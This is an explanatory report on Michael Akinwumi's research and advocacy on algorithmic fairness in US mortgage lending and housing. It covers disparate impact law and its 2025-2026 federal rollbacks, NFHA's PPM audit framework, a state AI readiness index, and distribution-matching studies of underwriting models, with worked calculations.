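# Michael Akinwumi's work on fairness in housing and lending algorithms

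## Akinwumi's role and the law behind the work

Michael Akinwumi is an applied mathematician who heads the Responsible AI Lab at the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights organisation that fights discrimination in housing and lending. His published work covers models that approve or price mortgages and chatbots that people ask about neighbourhoods. He and his co-authors have proposed ways to audit these systems and to reduce the racial gaps that mortgage models produce. He has also worked on how to detect when a chatbot directs people to different areas because of their race.

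Akinwumi came to the subject from industry. According to *Michael Akinwumi, PhD*, a National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) staff biography, he holds a doctorate from the University of Alberta and previously led work on recommender systems, machine learning and the governance of such systems in financial technology, banking and insurance. It lists his post as Chief Responsible AI Officer. NFHA's speaker profile, *Dr. Michael Akinwumi*, lists his later title, Chief AI Officer and Head of the Responsible AI Lab, and adds that he advises AI companies. His job combines research with advocacy, and NFHA sues, lobbies and files comments on the same questions that the Lab studies. This is a reason to look at the methods before accepting a headline finding, though it doesn't make the finding wrong.

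The Lab grew out of a lawsuit against Facebook. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) writes in *Responsible AI Lab* that the litigation convinced it that automated systems were "the new civil and human rights frontier". The Lab began with what NFHA calls tech equity, meaning fair access to housing through automated systems. It now also works on privacy, explainability, reliability and "controllability", which includes deciding when a human process should replace an automated one.

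The main datable works are these:

- **2021:** an agenda on AI and fair lending for federal financial regulators, which Akinwumi and co-authors wrote for the Brookings Institution.
- **2022:** Purpose, Process, and Monitoring (PPM), NFHA's framework for auditing algorithms.
- **2024:** "Science for the People", an essay on scientists who work with policymakers, which Nautilus' *Michael Akinwumi* dates to October, during a fellowship on state AI policy.
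- **2026:** the National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026), which Akinwumi wrote with nine colleagues.

The mortgage studies and the chatbot audit also date from the same years. The mortgage studies test distribution matching (training a model so that outcomes for a protected group and a comparison group have similar distributions) and a search for less discriminatory models. The chatbot audit checks for racial steering, which means directing home seekers towards or away from areas because of their race.

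### What the two statutes forbid

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 prohibits discrimination in the sale, rental or financing of homes because of race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status or national origin. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) investigates complaints under the Act. The Act also bars any statement or advertisement about the sale or rental of a home that indicates a preference based on one of these characteristics, as a mortgage lawyer explains in National Mortgage Professional's *Marketing AI Is Where The Fair-Housing Bodies Are Buried* (2026).

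The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers all kinds of credit, including car loans and credit cards. Congress passed it in 1974 to stop discrimination based on sex or marital status. In 1976, Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin and age, and also protected people who receive public assistance or exercise their rights under consumer credit law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, the main regulation under ECOA.

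A mortgage lender must comply with both statutes. This overlap is important in 2026 because the two are no longer in the same legal position.

### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and proxies

A lender that scores mortgage applicants with a statistical model engages in disparate treatment if it feeds race into the model or requires a higher score from Black applicants. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic or a stand-in for it.

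Now suppose the model excludes race but includes the applicant's current ZIP code, because late payments vary by area. Many American neighbourhoods are segregated enough that a ZIP code carries information about race, which makes it a proxy. If using the ZIP code lowers approvals for Black applicants and the lender has no adequate justification for using it, the result is disparate impact, which means unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule or model that looks neutral.

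Whether using a proxy counts as disparate treatment or disparate impact depends on intent. A lender that chose the ZIP code because it tracks race has committed disparate treatment, while a lender that chose it to predict default, with no thought of race, faces at most a disparate impact claim. Machine learning makes this distinction harder to apply because an algorithm can reconstruct much of the information in a ZIP code from a combination of other inputs, even if no one at the lender chose a proxy.

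### The three steps of a claim

A gap in outcomes only opens a disparate impact case. HUD's regulation divides the claim into three steps, which the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comments on HUD’s Implementation of the Fair Housing Act’s Disparate Impact Standard* (2026) sets out. Applied to the invented lender, they run as follows:

1. The claimant shows that a particular practice caused, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect. Here, that means showing that the ZIP code input lowers the approval rate of Black applicants.
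2. The lender may answer that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. It might show that the ZIP code improves its predictions of default.
3. The claimant can still win by identifying another practice that would serve that interest with less discriminatory effect. Suppose a model that drops the ZIP code and adds rent payment history predicts default about as well, and approves more Black applicants.

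That substitute model is called a less discriminatory algorithm (LDA). It does the same job about as well, with smaller disparities between groups. Akinwumi's mortgage work matters legally because a claimant has to identify such a model at step three, and a computer search can find one. A lender can avoid the claim by running the search on its own model before using it.

This step is difficult for two reasons. The regulation doesn't define "about as well" numerically, so a lender and a claimant can agree on every figure and still disagree about whether a small loss of accuracy is acceptable. The claimant also bears the burden, but usually has neither the lender's model nor its data.

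### The adverse impact ratio

A common measure of the disparity at step one is the adverse impact ratio, which is the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. If the lender approves 60% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. Equal rates give a ratio of 1. The disparity looks larger when measured by refusals, because the lender refused Black applicants at twice the rate of white applicants (40% versus 20%).

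A ratio below 1 does not by itself prove discrimination. Suppose the lender ignores ZIP codes entirely and approves 90% of applicants with strong credit files and 40% of those with weak ones, whatever their race. Suppose also that 80% of the white applicants and 40% of the Black applicants have strong files. Then:

- White approval rate: (0.8 × 90%) + (0.2 × 40%) = 80%
- Black approval rate: (0.4 × 90%) + (0.6 × 40%) = 60%

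The ratio is again 0.75, although the lender approves strong files at one rate and weak files at another, regardless of race. The lender could still be liable, because its definition of a strong file is itself a rule that looks neutral, and a claimant may challenge it. To succeed, the challenge has to withstand the lender's justification and the search for an alternative.

Small samples can mislead too. If a lender approves three of five applicants from one group and four of five from another, the ratio is also 0.75, but one more approval in the first group would close the gap. A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that a lender is fair either, because the ratio counts only people who applied.

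### Where the law stands in late 2026

Federal agencies moved away from disparate impact liability in 2025 and 2026. In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate such liability "to the maximum degree possible". Disparate treatment remains unlawful under both statutes.

HUD first wrote its disparate impact test into regulation in 2013. The Supreme Court held in 2015, in the *Inclusive Communities* case, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. HUD revised the rule in 2020, a federal court in Massachusetts blocked the revision before it took effect, and HUD restored the 2013 version in 2023. In September 2025 the National Fair Housing Alliance (2025) protested that HUD had sent a new "final rule" to the White House budget office without asking for public comment. On 14 January 2026, HUD (2026) published a proposal to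 delete the regulation and leave disparate impact to the courts.

The deletion was still a proposal in August, according to a supplemental notice from HUD (2026) that also proposed similar cuts to the civil rights rules for recipients of HUD funding. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and Unfair Discrimination Enforcement* calls the January proposal "still-pending" and says comments on the August notice close on 9 October.

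HUD's reasons in January mostly concerned who should interpret the law. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of statutes, so HUD believes its regulation carries no special weight. It also says the regulation lags behind developing case law. HUD adopted a stronger complaint as well, that its rules presumed unlawful discrimination whenever outcomes differed between groups. The National Fair Housing Alliance has the better argument on this point, because the three steps contain no such presumption and HUD cited the executive order for the claim rather than its own experience handling cases.

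NFHA's larger objection is that "leaving it to the courts" misdescribes the repeal. Courts already decide what the Act means, and the regulation doesn't stop them. The repeal would remove the standard that HUD's own investigators and administrative judges apply to complaints. HUD received 1,710 complaints in 2024. The statute requires HUD to investigate every complaint, and NFHA argues that the agency may not drop a category that the Supreme Court has recognised. NFHA cites a September 2025 memorandum that told staff to prioritise openly discriminatory conduct over "tenuous theories of discrimination".

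NFHA also cites a *New York Times* report from that month that HUD had issued four charges of discrimination in 2025, compared with an average of 35 in earlier years. The 2025 figure covers only part of the year and includes every kind of charge, so it is evidence of weaker enforcement in general. The memorandum relates more directly to disparate impact.

HUD went deeper in August, arguing that because an organisation may not know its outcomes differ by race until it checks, the threat of liability pushes it to check, and then perhaps to adjust its decisions by race, which the Constitution restricts. HUD was writing about recipients of federal money, but the argument also applies to Akinwumi's methods, since nobody can measure a racial gap without recorded or estimated data on race. Whether narrowing the gap amounts to treating people by race may depend on how the model does it. Choosing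 between two models that both ignore race is easier to defend than giving a model a racial target.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April, removed the "effects test", the Bureau's term for disparate impact, from ECOA's regulation and added a statement that ECOA does not recognise it. The Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), gives the effective date as 21 July 2026. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants. According to *12 CFR Part 1002*, a summary on the CFPB's website, it stops lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes, which serve groups that lack access to credit.

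The CFPB bases its argument on the wording of the two statutes. The Fair Housing Act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, a phrase about consequences that the Supreme Court treated as central in 2015. ECOA has no similar phrase and forbids a creditor to "discriminate" on certain grounds. The effects test was added to Regulation B in 1977 based only on committee reports. The CFPB also had a practical concern, similar to HUD's, that lenders afraid of liability would avoid policies that widen access to credit overall.

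The textual argument is respectable, but the Supreme Court has held that the Fair Housing Act's section on mortgages allows disparate impact claims, even though that section also has no language about effects. The Bureau answers that an exemption for appraisers in that section makes sense only if such claims exist, and that ECOA has no equivalent. A 1976 Senate report also supported opponents, stating that courts and agencies "are free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". By the Bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have found that ECOA allows these claims and two more have assumed it, though the Bureau faults the rulings for not analysing the text.

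The Supreme Court has never decided the question for ECOA. HUD cites *Loper Bright* to play down its own regulation, but under that decision judges owe no deference to the Bureau's new reading either.

The Bureau received about 64,500 comments, and most opposed the change. Many objectors argued that disparate impact matters most for automated credit models, where intent is hard to prove. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, wrote in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule "guts CFPB fair lending enforcement". Some of the rule's supporters asked the Bureau to confirm that lenders could keep estimating applicants' race to test their own policies, since the Fair Housing Act and state laws would still expose lenders to claims.

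The amendment changes less than it seems to for the hypothetical mortgage lender. A claimant can still challenge the ZIP code model in court under the Fair Housing Act. Under ECOA, deliberately using a neutral criterion as a proxy is still disparate treatment, according to the lawyer in National Mortgage Professional. The amendment affects lenders outside housing more, such as car finance companies, because the Fair Housing Act generally does not cover them.

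On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable in fields including lending and housing. The National Fair Housing Alliance welcomed the guidance in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026). Such guidance sets out what the states intend to enforce, but it does not bind courts.

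Fifteen states and the District of Columbia went further in March, suing HUD over its 2025 guidance. According to the National Law Review's *State AGs Sue HUD Over Guidance Narrowing Fair Housing Enforcement* (2026), they say the guidance makes funding for state agencies conditional on limiting protections that go beyond federal law. It is uncertain how much this will affect algorithms. As of June 2026, the lawyer in National Mortgage Professional had found no public settlement from 2025 or 2026 in which a state attorney general directly addressed AI-driven mortgage marketing.

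## The audit framework and the case for requiring it

A lender can take race and the obvious proxies out of its mortgage model and still have a disparate impact. In *Purpose, Process, and Monitoring* (2022), Akinwumi, NFHA president Lisa Rice and Snigdha Sharma, then NFHA's tech equity analyst, proposed auditing the whole system. They criticised fair lending analysis for often looking only at a model's individual inputs and statistical outputs. Unfairness can also enter when managers decide what the model should maximise, or when engineers fill gaps in the data and choose between candidate models. It can enter after launch too, if applicants no longer resemble the people in the training data.

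PPM covers credit scores, tenant screening, insurance scores and advertising as well as mortgages. A lender might, for example, train a model to predict whether a borrower will fall seriously behind on payments within two years, and reject applicants whose predicted risk is above a cut-off.

### One mortgage model from start to finish

In the Purpose stage, before any question about code, the auditor asks what the lender's goals are, whose interests they serve (borrowers', shareholders' or executives') and how the lender measures those interests. The auditor also asks what the algorithm optimises. An underwriting model might minimise defaults, or it might maximise interest or profit, and these targets favour different people. For example, a borrower who reliably pays an unnecessarily high rate is very desirable to a lender whose model maximises interest.

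The auditor then checks whether the data represent the problem. Falling behind on payments within two years is only a rough measure of being unable to afford a loan, since people also miss payments because of illness or divorce. The lender should show how well the data represent each protected group, which metrics it will use for accuracy and fairness, what uses it will permit, and how the cut-off affects disparities. Akinwumi and colleagues accept that some systems are too harmful to build, but they don't explain how an auditor would recognise one or who could stop the lender from building it.

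The Process stage has five parts, and the first is staff. The auditor looks at who built the model, including the team's race and sex and its training in fair lending, privacy and civil rights. The case for training is easy to make, but the evidence that diverse teams catch more problems is weaker. Akinwumi, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *An AI fair lending policy agenda for the federal financial regulators*, cite business magazines that link diversity to innovation and profits, which does not show that diversity makes credit models fairer. Their better example is Joy Buolamwini, a Black computer scientist who discovered that facial recognition worked well for her white friends but not for her.

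The auditor requests an imbalance report, which shows how each input is distributed across outcomes and protected groups, and a missing-data report, which shows where the gaps are. Suppose the lender has no rent records for 10% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants. If it fills each gap with a poor payment record, the model will penalise people for information that the lender failed to collect. The auditor also asks why the lender kept some inputs and dropped others, and checks that the training and testing data show similar patterns.

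The third part is the model. The lender gives the auditor its training algorithm, its settings, any fairness constraints and the results of its proxy tests. PPM doesn't require a particular proxy test, but a common one is to try to predict applicants' race from the model's inputs. The auditor also requests evidence that the lender chose the least discriminatory model that meets its objective, and an analysis of how changes in settings affected the LDA search. This analysis matters because a lender could try only three models and still report that it found nothing better.

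The auditor then examines outcomes by comparing the final model with the goals from the Purpose stage, comparing its results on training and test data, and looking for market conditions that might make it fail. The auditor also reviews explanations of individual predictions. Akinwumi and colleagues suggest concentrating on the highest and lowest tenths of scores and including every racial group in the sample. That focus is odd for a mortgage model, because the applicants whose result could easily have gone the other way are near the cut-off. If the lender approves 70% of applicants, the cut-off falls around the third tenth from the bottom.

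In the last part of Process, the lender records the model's assumptions and the situations in which it should not be used. For example, a model trained on home purchase loans may be unreliable for refinancing.

### Checking the model after launch

During Monitoring, the auditor compares the applications the lender now receives with the data used to train its model. Different information may be missing, or the lender may be filling gaps by a different method. Akinwumi and colleagues warn that a statistically significant difference in missing data can harm consumers, especially consumers of colour. Statistical significance is a weak guide, because a lender with a million applications will find trivial differences significant, while a small lender may miss large ones.

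The auditor also measures how far the distributions of inputs and predictions have shifted. One measure that PPM names is the population stability index (PSI). The auditor sorts scores into bins and adds up the following quantity over all the bins, where p is a bin's share in training and q is its share in production:

(p − q) × ln(p / q)

Suppose the lender splits scores at the training median, so that 50% of applicants fall in each bin. In production, 70% fall in the upper bin and 30% in the lower one.

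- Upper bin: (0.5 − 0.7) × ln(0.5 / 0.7) = 0.067
- Lower bin: (0.5 − 0.3) × ln(0.5 / 0.3) = 0.102
- PSI: 0.067 + 0.102 = 0.169, or about 0.17

Identical distributions give a PSI of zero. No bin can contribute a negative amount, so shifts in different bins can't cancel out. But the index doesn't show direction, so a move to 30/70 gives the same 0.17 as a move to 70/30. PPM sets no cut-off. Credit modellers often treat a value below 0.1 as stable and a value above 0.25 as a reason to act, and this lender would fall between the two.

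A PSI for the whole pool can also hide a large change in a small group. Suppose Black applicants make up 10% of the pool and the share of them in the upper bin falls from 50% to 20%, while everyone else's scores stay the same. The PSI for Black applicants alone is about 0.42, but for the whole pool it is only 0.004, so a lender that reported only the pool's PSI would look stable. PPM partly addresses this because the auditor also compares fairness metrics for each protected group before and after launch.

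These comparisons help the lender decide whether to retrain, patch or retire the model. The auditor also reviews the model's defences against attacks on privacy and integrity. One defence is differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise so that a model reveals little about any one person in its training data. It guards against membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether somebody's record was in that data. PPM overstates what this attack reveals. In its example, an attacker who is 95% sure that a person's record trained an underwriting model is also 95% sure that the person belongs to the "deny" group. That follows only if the training data consist entirely of rejected applicants. Otherwise the attacker has learned only that the person applied or borrowed, which is still private.

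### What PPM borrowed, and what happened to it

PPM combines three existing sources. The first is CRISP-DM, an industry standard for data projects, which gave PPM the idea of following a project through its life. PPM's Purpose stage audits CRISP-DM's first two steps, business understanding and data understanding. The second source is a 2021 proposal from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that describes how bias can enter before design, during development and after deployment. The third is SR 11-7, guidance on model risk that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued in 2011. It covers how banks should develop, validate and use models safely.

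In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps much of what PPM borrowed from SR 11-7, including a clear statement of purpose, testing on unseen data, monitoring after launch and "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts with enough independence and standing to force changes. A bank that follows the guidance will already have part of the documentation that a PPM auditor asks for.

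Lenders have less reason to follow the guidance, though. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and many mortgage lenders aren't banks at all. They also exclude generative AI, so the guidance would not cover a bank's chatbot.

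### Is it a gold standard?

Akinwumi and colleagues write that NFHA believes PPM "represents the gold standard" for auditing algorithms, but also that NFHA hopes it will become one. The second claim is easier to accept because they didn't compare PPM with other audit methods, test it on a model with a known bias or include a worked audit. In a press release quoted in National Mortgage News' *A.I. decisioning audit structure launched by housing group*, Akinwumi said that PPM would "drastically limit the capacity of models to harm consumers if embraced by the industry". That prediction depends on adoption as well as on the method.

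There is little evidence that organisations have adopted PPM. An NFHA profile from around 2023, *National Fair Housing Alliance*, lists the Ohio state government and the Urban Institute, a research organisation, as current users. It doesn't identify the systems they examined or include their findings. No completed PPM audit appears to be public, so an outsider can't tell whether PPM finds problems that an ordinary fair lending review would miss.

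PPM also has no pass mark. The auditor judges the final model against goals and metrics that the lender set in the Purpose stage. A lender with an adverse impact ratio of 0.75 could supply every document, record the ratio accurately, and truthfully advertise that it had completed a PPM audit. Two competent auditors could read the same file and disagree about whether the model should be used.

It is reasonable for PPM not to set a fixed threshold, because the law sets no single number either and lenders would be tempted to aim just above one. But PPM could have used available numerical bands to trigger a deeper search for alternatives, without treating them as proof of fairness or discrimination. Saleh (2022), in *A Conceptual Introduction to Machine Learning*, sorted US mortgage outcomes into adverse impact ratios below 80%, from 80% to 90%, and above 90%. Kareem Saleh, chief executive of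 the fair lending software company FairPlay, also spoke at NFHA's *Virtual Briefing* (2022), which presented the framework to the public in March of that year.

Access is the more serious problem, because PPM repeatedly tells the auditor to request evidence that a private auditor can't compel a lender to produce. A lender can refuse, or supply the model without the record of the alternatives the lender rejected. PPM also doesn't require the auditor to be independent of the lender.

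Alex Engler, a Brookings Institution researcher who also spoke at the briefing, argued that audits must be independent and adversarial, with extensive access to data and algorithms, and that this will often require government action. He compared these audits with financial audits, which work partly because auditors are legally liable for fraud and overseen by a regulator. Markets also reward honest accounts, an incentive he thought was missing for algorithmic discrimination. He expected audits to help against discrimination but mostly not to help rejected applicants understand the decisions about them, because audits explain a system as a whole.

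### What the federal regulators did

The case for requiring audits predates PPM. In July 2021, a coalition of civil rights, consumer and technology groups sent five federal financial regulators a letter, *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which PPM credits to NFHA. The coalition first asked the agencies to define "model risk" to include discriminatory outcomes for consumers as well as a bank's own losses. It also wanted assessors independent of the model's developers, records of the alternatives lenders had considered, and archives of data and code for regulators to inspect. The letter was stricter about assessors' independence than PPM, which followed seven months later.

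Akinwumi and Rice published the Brookings agenda in December with Maureen Yap and two FairPlay executives, Saleh and John Merrill. They asked regulators to test high-risk credit models for disparate impact at each stage of development, search for LDAs during examinations, and tell lenders their search methods so that lenders could use them too. They argued that outsiders lack the resources and information to police every lender's models.

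Akinwumi and colleagues also wanted regulators to test any model that screens out applicants, whatever the lender calls it. Some lenders run a "fraud" model before the credit model and leave the people it rejects out of their fair lending tests, which can distort the results. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply, and the fraud model rejects 20 of the Black applicants and 5 of the white applicants. The lender then approves 48 of the remaining 80 Black applicants and 76 of the remaining 95 white applicants. It reports approval rates of 60% and 80%, a ratio of 0.75. Counting everyone who applied, the rates are 48% and 76%, a ratio of 0.63.

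They also asked for:

- the same tests on credit scores and models that lenders buy from vendors;
- guidance on whether developers may use race data in training to reduce disparities;
- rejection notices that tell applicants which changes would most improve their chances;
- the release of more mortgage data, including credit scores, so that outsiders can test fairness methods.

The regulators in effect rejected the central request. In 2011 they had said model risk could cause financial loss, poor decisions or damage to a bank's reputation. In 2026 the Federal Reserve and the other two agencies defined it as "the potential for adverse financial consequences". Under that definition, wrongly denying someone a mortgage counts only if it costs the bank money, for example through a lawsuit. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded the agency's 1997 guidance on examining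 credit scoring models, together with an appendix on compliance.

The request on vendors fared slightly better. The new guidance tells banks to understand and monitor the models they buy, but it accepts that a vendor may withhold code, data and methods. A bank without these can still measure disparities in a model's decisions, but it can't easily search for a better version.

The CFPB weakened the case for LDA searches when it removed disparate impact from its ECOA regulation, a change that NFHA is fighting in court. HUD's proposed repeal of its disparate-impact rule would remove another federal basis for the searches, but lenders still have reason to run them as long as courts allow disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

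In November 2026 examiners received a framework from the OCC (2026) that is closer in form to PPM's checklist. It covers banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including in credit decisions, and has components for purpose, data, privacy, testing, monitoring and independent challenge. According to Newsroom America, it is a resource for examiners and creates no new expectations for banks. Akinwumi and his co-authors had wanted a duty to use PPM's checklist, but the OCC framework carries no such duty.

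In *National Fair Housing Alliance Outlines Key Considerations for OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), NFHA also asked the head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for technology that guards against discrimination, a more diverse scientific workforce, affordable internet access and consultation with civil rights groups. Akinwumi said in the statement that innovation requires "embedding civil rights principles" in the system that produces it. These aims, which don't include mandatory audits, are too general to judge as met or unmet. In November 2025, NFHA (2025) told the same office that it opposed weakening any civil rights regulation.

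### State legislators and the AI Readiness Index

Akinwumi had turned to state policy before the federal reversals. In 2024 he became a Civic Science Fellow at Rutgers University's Eagleton Institute of Politics, assigned to write guidance on AI regulation for state legislators, according to Civic Science Fellows' *Michael Segun Akinwumi*. That guidance later became software. In Civic Science Fellows' *Bridging the AI Divide, One State at a Time* (2025), Akinwumi estimated that only about 4% of state lawmakers have backgrounds in science, engineering or healthcare, and noted that states have no equivalent of the White House science office.

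A legislator or aide picks a state and a sector (housing, healthcare or finance). The software collects the state's AI bills, identifies the issues they raise and matches those issues to the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of known risks. It then drafts recommendations, which users can question or challenge. The Eagleton Institute of Politics' *Actionable AI Insights for State Leaders* describes a further step in which scientists and policy experts review and refine the results.

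Akinwumi found that some states couldn't carry out the recommendations, so he added an index of how prepared each state is. *The State AI Preparedness Project* (2024), from the New Jersey State Policy Lab, introduced the index, which has four pillars: government, AI workforce, data and infrastructure. Akinwumi developed it with Ojobo Agbo Eje, Itzhak Yanovitzky and Kristoffer Shields, all at Rutgers.

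New Jersey State Policy Lab's *The State AI Readiness Index* (2025) reported that by May 2025 the team had placed about 10 states in a high-readiness group and about 30 in a medium one. The ranking was uncertain because many states published little usable data, officials were hard to reach, and the team was still reviewing its weights. The team had narrowed the next version to a few states. Its report also lists Illinois among states that lack a fully developed AI strategy, then cites it as an example of a state with a detailed one.

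A more serious limitation for audits is that the index measures a state's ability to adopt AI. A strong technology industry raises the rating, and the team counts Silicon Valley in California's favor, but the rating is a poor guide to whether a state protects people from a discriminatory mortgage model. Matching advice to a state's capacity makes it practical, but states with the least oversight could get the weakest recommendations, even though a national lender may use the same model everywhere.

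It is also unclear whether legislators use any of this. In *Guiding State AI Policy with Actionable Data-Driven Insights*, Akinwumi and Yanovitzky (2026) promised preliminary findings on how policymakers use the tool, but their slides of the same title (Yanovitzky and Akinwumi, 2026) contain none. They explain the design in the slides by arguing that a tool should fit the way policymakers already work, because policymakers more often take ideas from research than apply its results directly. They also call it a "research and policy advocacy tool", which fits poorly with Eagleton's promise of objective insights, and legislators should know that the recommendations come with a point of view.

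State law is changing, though not steadily towards mandatory audits. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI consumer protection law in May 2026, and the new version takes effect in January 2027, according to the Mortgage Bankers Association's *State Artificial Intelligence Law and the Real Estate Finance Industry*. In *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front* (Brown, 2026), civil rights advocates say new federal policies could hinder states from regulating discriminatory AI.

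State bank supervisors may offer a more direct route. They oversee about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Akinwumi was on the programme for NFHA's *Where States Lead*, a 30 September webinar for state and local enforcement agencies whose agenda included how to obtain and evaluate information about algorithms under existing powers. Unlike a private PPM auditor, an agency that can subpoena a lender's model and its search records doesn't need the lender's permission.

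## Two ways to reduce disparities in mortgage models

An auditor using PPM requests evidence of an LDA search, but PPM doesn't cover how to run one. Akinwumi has co-written studies of two methods. Distribution matching, which he and colleagues tested with FairPlay in 2024, penalises a model for gaps between groups while it trains. Horizontal search, which he and four colleagues proposed in 2025, compares several ordinary kinds of model to find the one that best balances the value of the loans against the denial of Black applicants.

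### How distribution matching works

An underwriting model usually learns by minimising its prediction loss, which measures how far its predictions are from what borrowers actually did. Distribution matching adds a penalty:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × distance between group distributions

The developer chooses λ, the weight on the distance. Suppose model A has a prediction loss of 0.200 and a distance of 0.10. Model B predicts slightly worse, with a loss of 0.205, but its distance is only 0.04.

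- At λ = 0, A's total is 0.200 and B's is 0.205, so A wins.
- At λ = 0.1, A's total is 0.200 + 0.010 = 0.210 and B's is 0.205 + 0.004 = 0.209, so B wins.

The switch happens at a λ of about 0.083. A lender can't choose λ by mathematics alone, because the right value depends on how much accuracy it will give up for a smaller gap.

Merrill, Jones and colleagues, in *Improving Mortgage Underwriting and Pricing Outcomes for Protected Classes through Distribution Matching*, a study that NFHA and FairPlay released in April 2024, measured the distance with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It compares each group's distribution with the average of the two. If p and q are the two groups' shares in a score bin and m is their average, the divergence is the sum over all bins of:

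½ × p × ln(p / m) + ½ × q × ln(q / m)

If 50% of Black applicants and 70% of white applicants fall in the upper of two bins, the divergence is about 0.02. The divergence is zero only when the two groups' distributions are identical. In that case, any cut-off gives both groups the same approval rate, and the adverse impact ratio is 1.

The developer needs data on race to calculate the penalty, but the model never takes race as an input. FairPlay's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the company's commercial product in the same way and says that ECOA "arguably requires" developers to consider protected status while building a model. FairPlay has a commercial interest in that reading of the law, which is harder to defend now that the CFPB has removed disparate impact from ECOA's regulation.

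An older technique, adversarial debiasing, trains a second model to predict an applicant's race from the first model's output, and trains the first to make those predictions fail. Merrill and colleagues argue that this training can be slow and unstable, whereas distribution matching needs only ordinary minimisation. Akinwumi spoke on a panel that discussed adversarial debiasing and fairness trade-offs at an April 2022 conference held by the research organisation FinRegLab (2022). The other speakers listed by the National Fair Housing Alliance (2022) came from the software companies H2O.ai, Zest AI and SolasAI. He also discussed fairer underwriting with Talia Gillis and Peter Zorn on FinRegLab's podcast *Reimagining Fairness in AI/ML Underwriting Models*.

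### What the 2024 study found

The team combined HMDA data, the loan application records that US lenders report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, with loan records from CoreLogic, a property data company. It used about 3.2 million loans from 2010 to 2016, training its models on loans made through 2014 and testing them on loans from 2015 and 2016.

The baseline was a neural network that predicted whether a borrower would fall 60 days behind on payments within four years. Its inputs included the borrower's FICO credit score, loan-to-value ratio, debt-to-income ratio, state and the channel through which the lender found the loan. The team built a linear version and a nonlinear one, then retrained both with penalties for disparities affecting several racial groups and women at the same time. A parallel set of models predicted each borrower's interest rate.

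Merrill and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a loan that went bad as riskier than one that didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. AUC was 0.80 nationally and 0.85 in Los Angeles, with or without the penalty. The pricing gap in the table is the difference between groups' average predicted rates, divided by the spread of those rates.

| Model | Adverse impact ratio, before → after | Pricing gap, before → after |
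|---|---|---|
| US, linear | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.30 → 0.20 |
| US, nonlinear | 0.75 → 0.85 | 0.45 → 0.35 |
| Los Angeles, linear | 0.65 → 0.75 | 0.55 → 0.40 |
| Los Angeles, nonlinear | 0.65 → 0.75 | 0.45 → 0.45 |

In a footnote to their 2025 paper, Akinwumi and his co-authors summarise these results as 13% smaller racial disparities in approvals and 20% lower borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants. The 13% is the rise in the nonlinear national model's ratio, from 0.75 to 0.85. The shortfall from parity shrank proportionally more, from 0.25 to 0.15. Because the team rounded every figure to the nearest 0.05, the true rise in the ratio could be anywhere from about 6% to 21%. The baseline was the team's own network, not a lender's working model.

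The footnote misstates the 20% figure. Merrill and colleagues reported a reduction in the gap in predicted prices, not in borrowing costs. Suppose a model predicts average rates of 4.0% for white borrowers and 4.5% for Black borrowers. Shrinking the gap by 20% would lower the Black average to 4.4% at best, and a model could achieve the same reduction by raising white borrowers' rates. Cutting Black borrowers' costs by 20% would lower their average rate to 3.6%.

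The 20% figure is imprecise even as a measure of the gap. The study divides each reduction by the new gap instead of the old one, so a fall from 0.30 to 0.20 becomes 50%. Calculated the usual way, the four reductions are 33%, 22%, 27% and zero. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that the pricing models were hard to interpret and lacked the Treasury bond rate, which lenders often use to set mortgage rates.

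### How strong the approval result is

The approval result is more promising, but it involved no real denials. The data contained only loans that lenders had made, so the team treated the lowest-scoring sixth as rejected. The experiment therefore can't show how applicants whom lenders actually rejected would have fared. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge this, call their findings preliminary and recommend repeating the study with declined applications. Including those applications would also help train the model, because the distance penalty can be calculated without knowing whether a loan was repaid.

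Two choices may have made the results look better than they are. The team ran 100 trials for each configuration and picked the winners by their performance on the test loans from 2015 and 2016. It left out loans from 2017, which outsiders could use for an independent test, but reported no results on untouched data. The team also rounded its results, which makes "no loss of accuracy" difficult to check, since an AUC of 0.80 could be anything from 0.775 to 0.825. Merrill and colleagues say that some fairer models matched the baseline to two decimal places, but their summary table is too coarse to confirm it.

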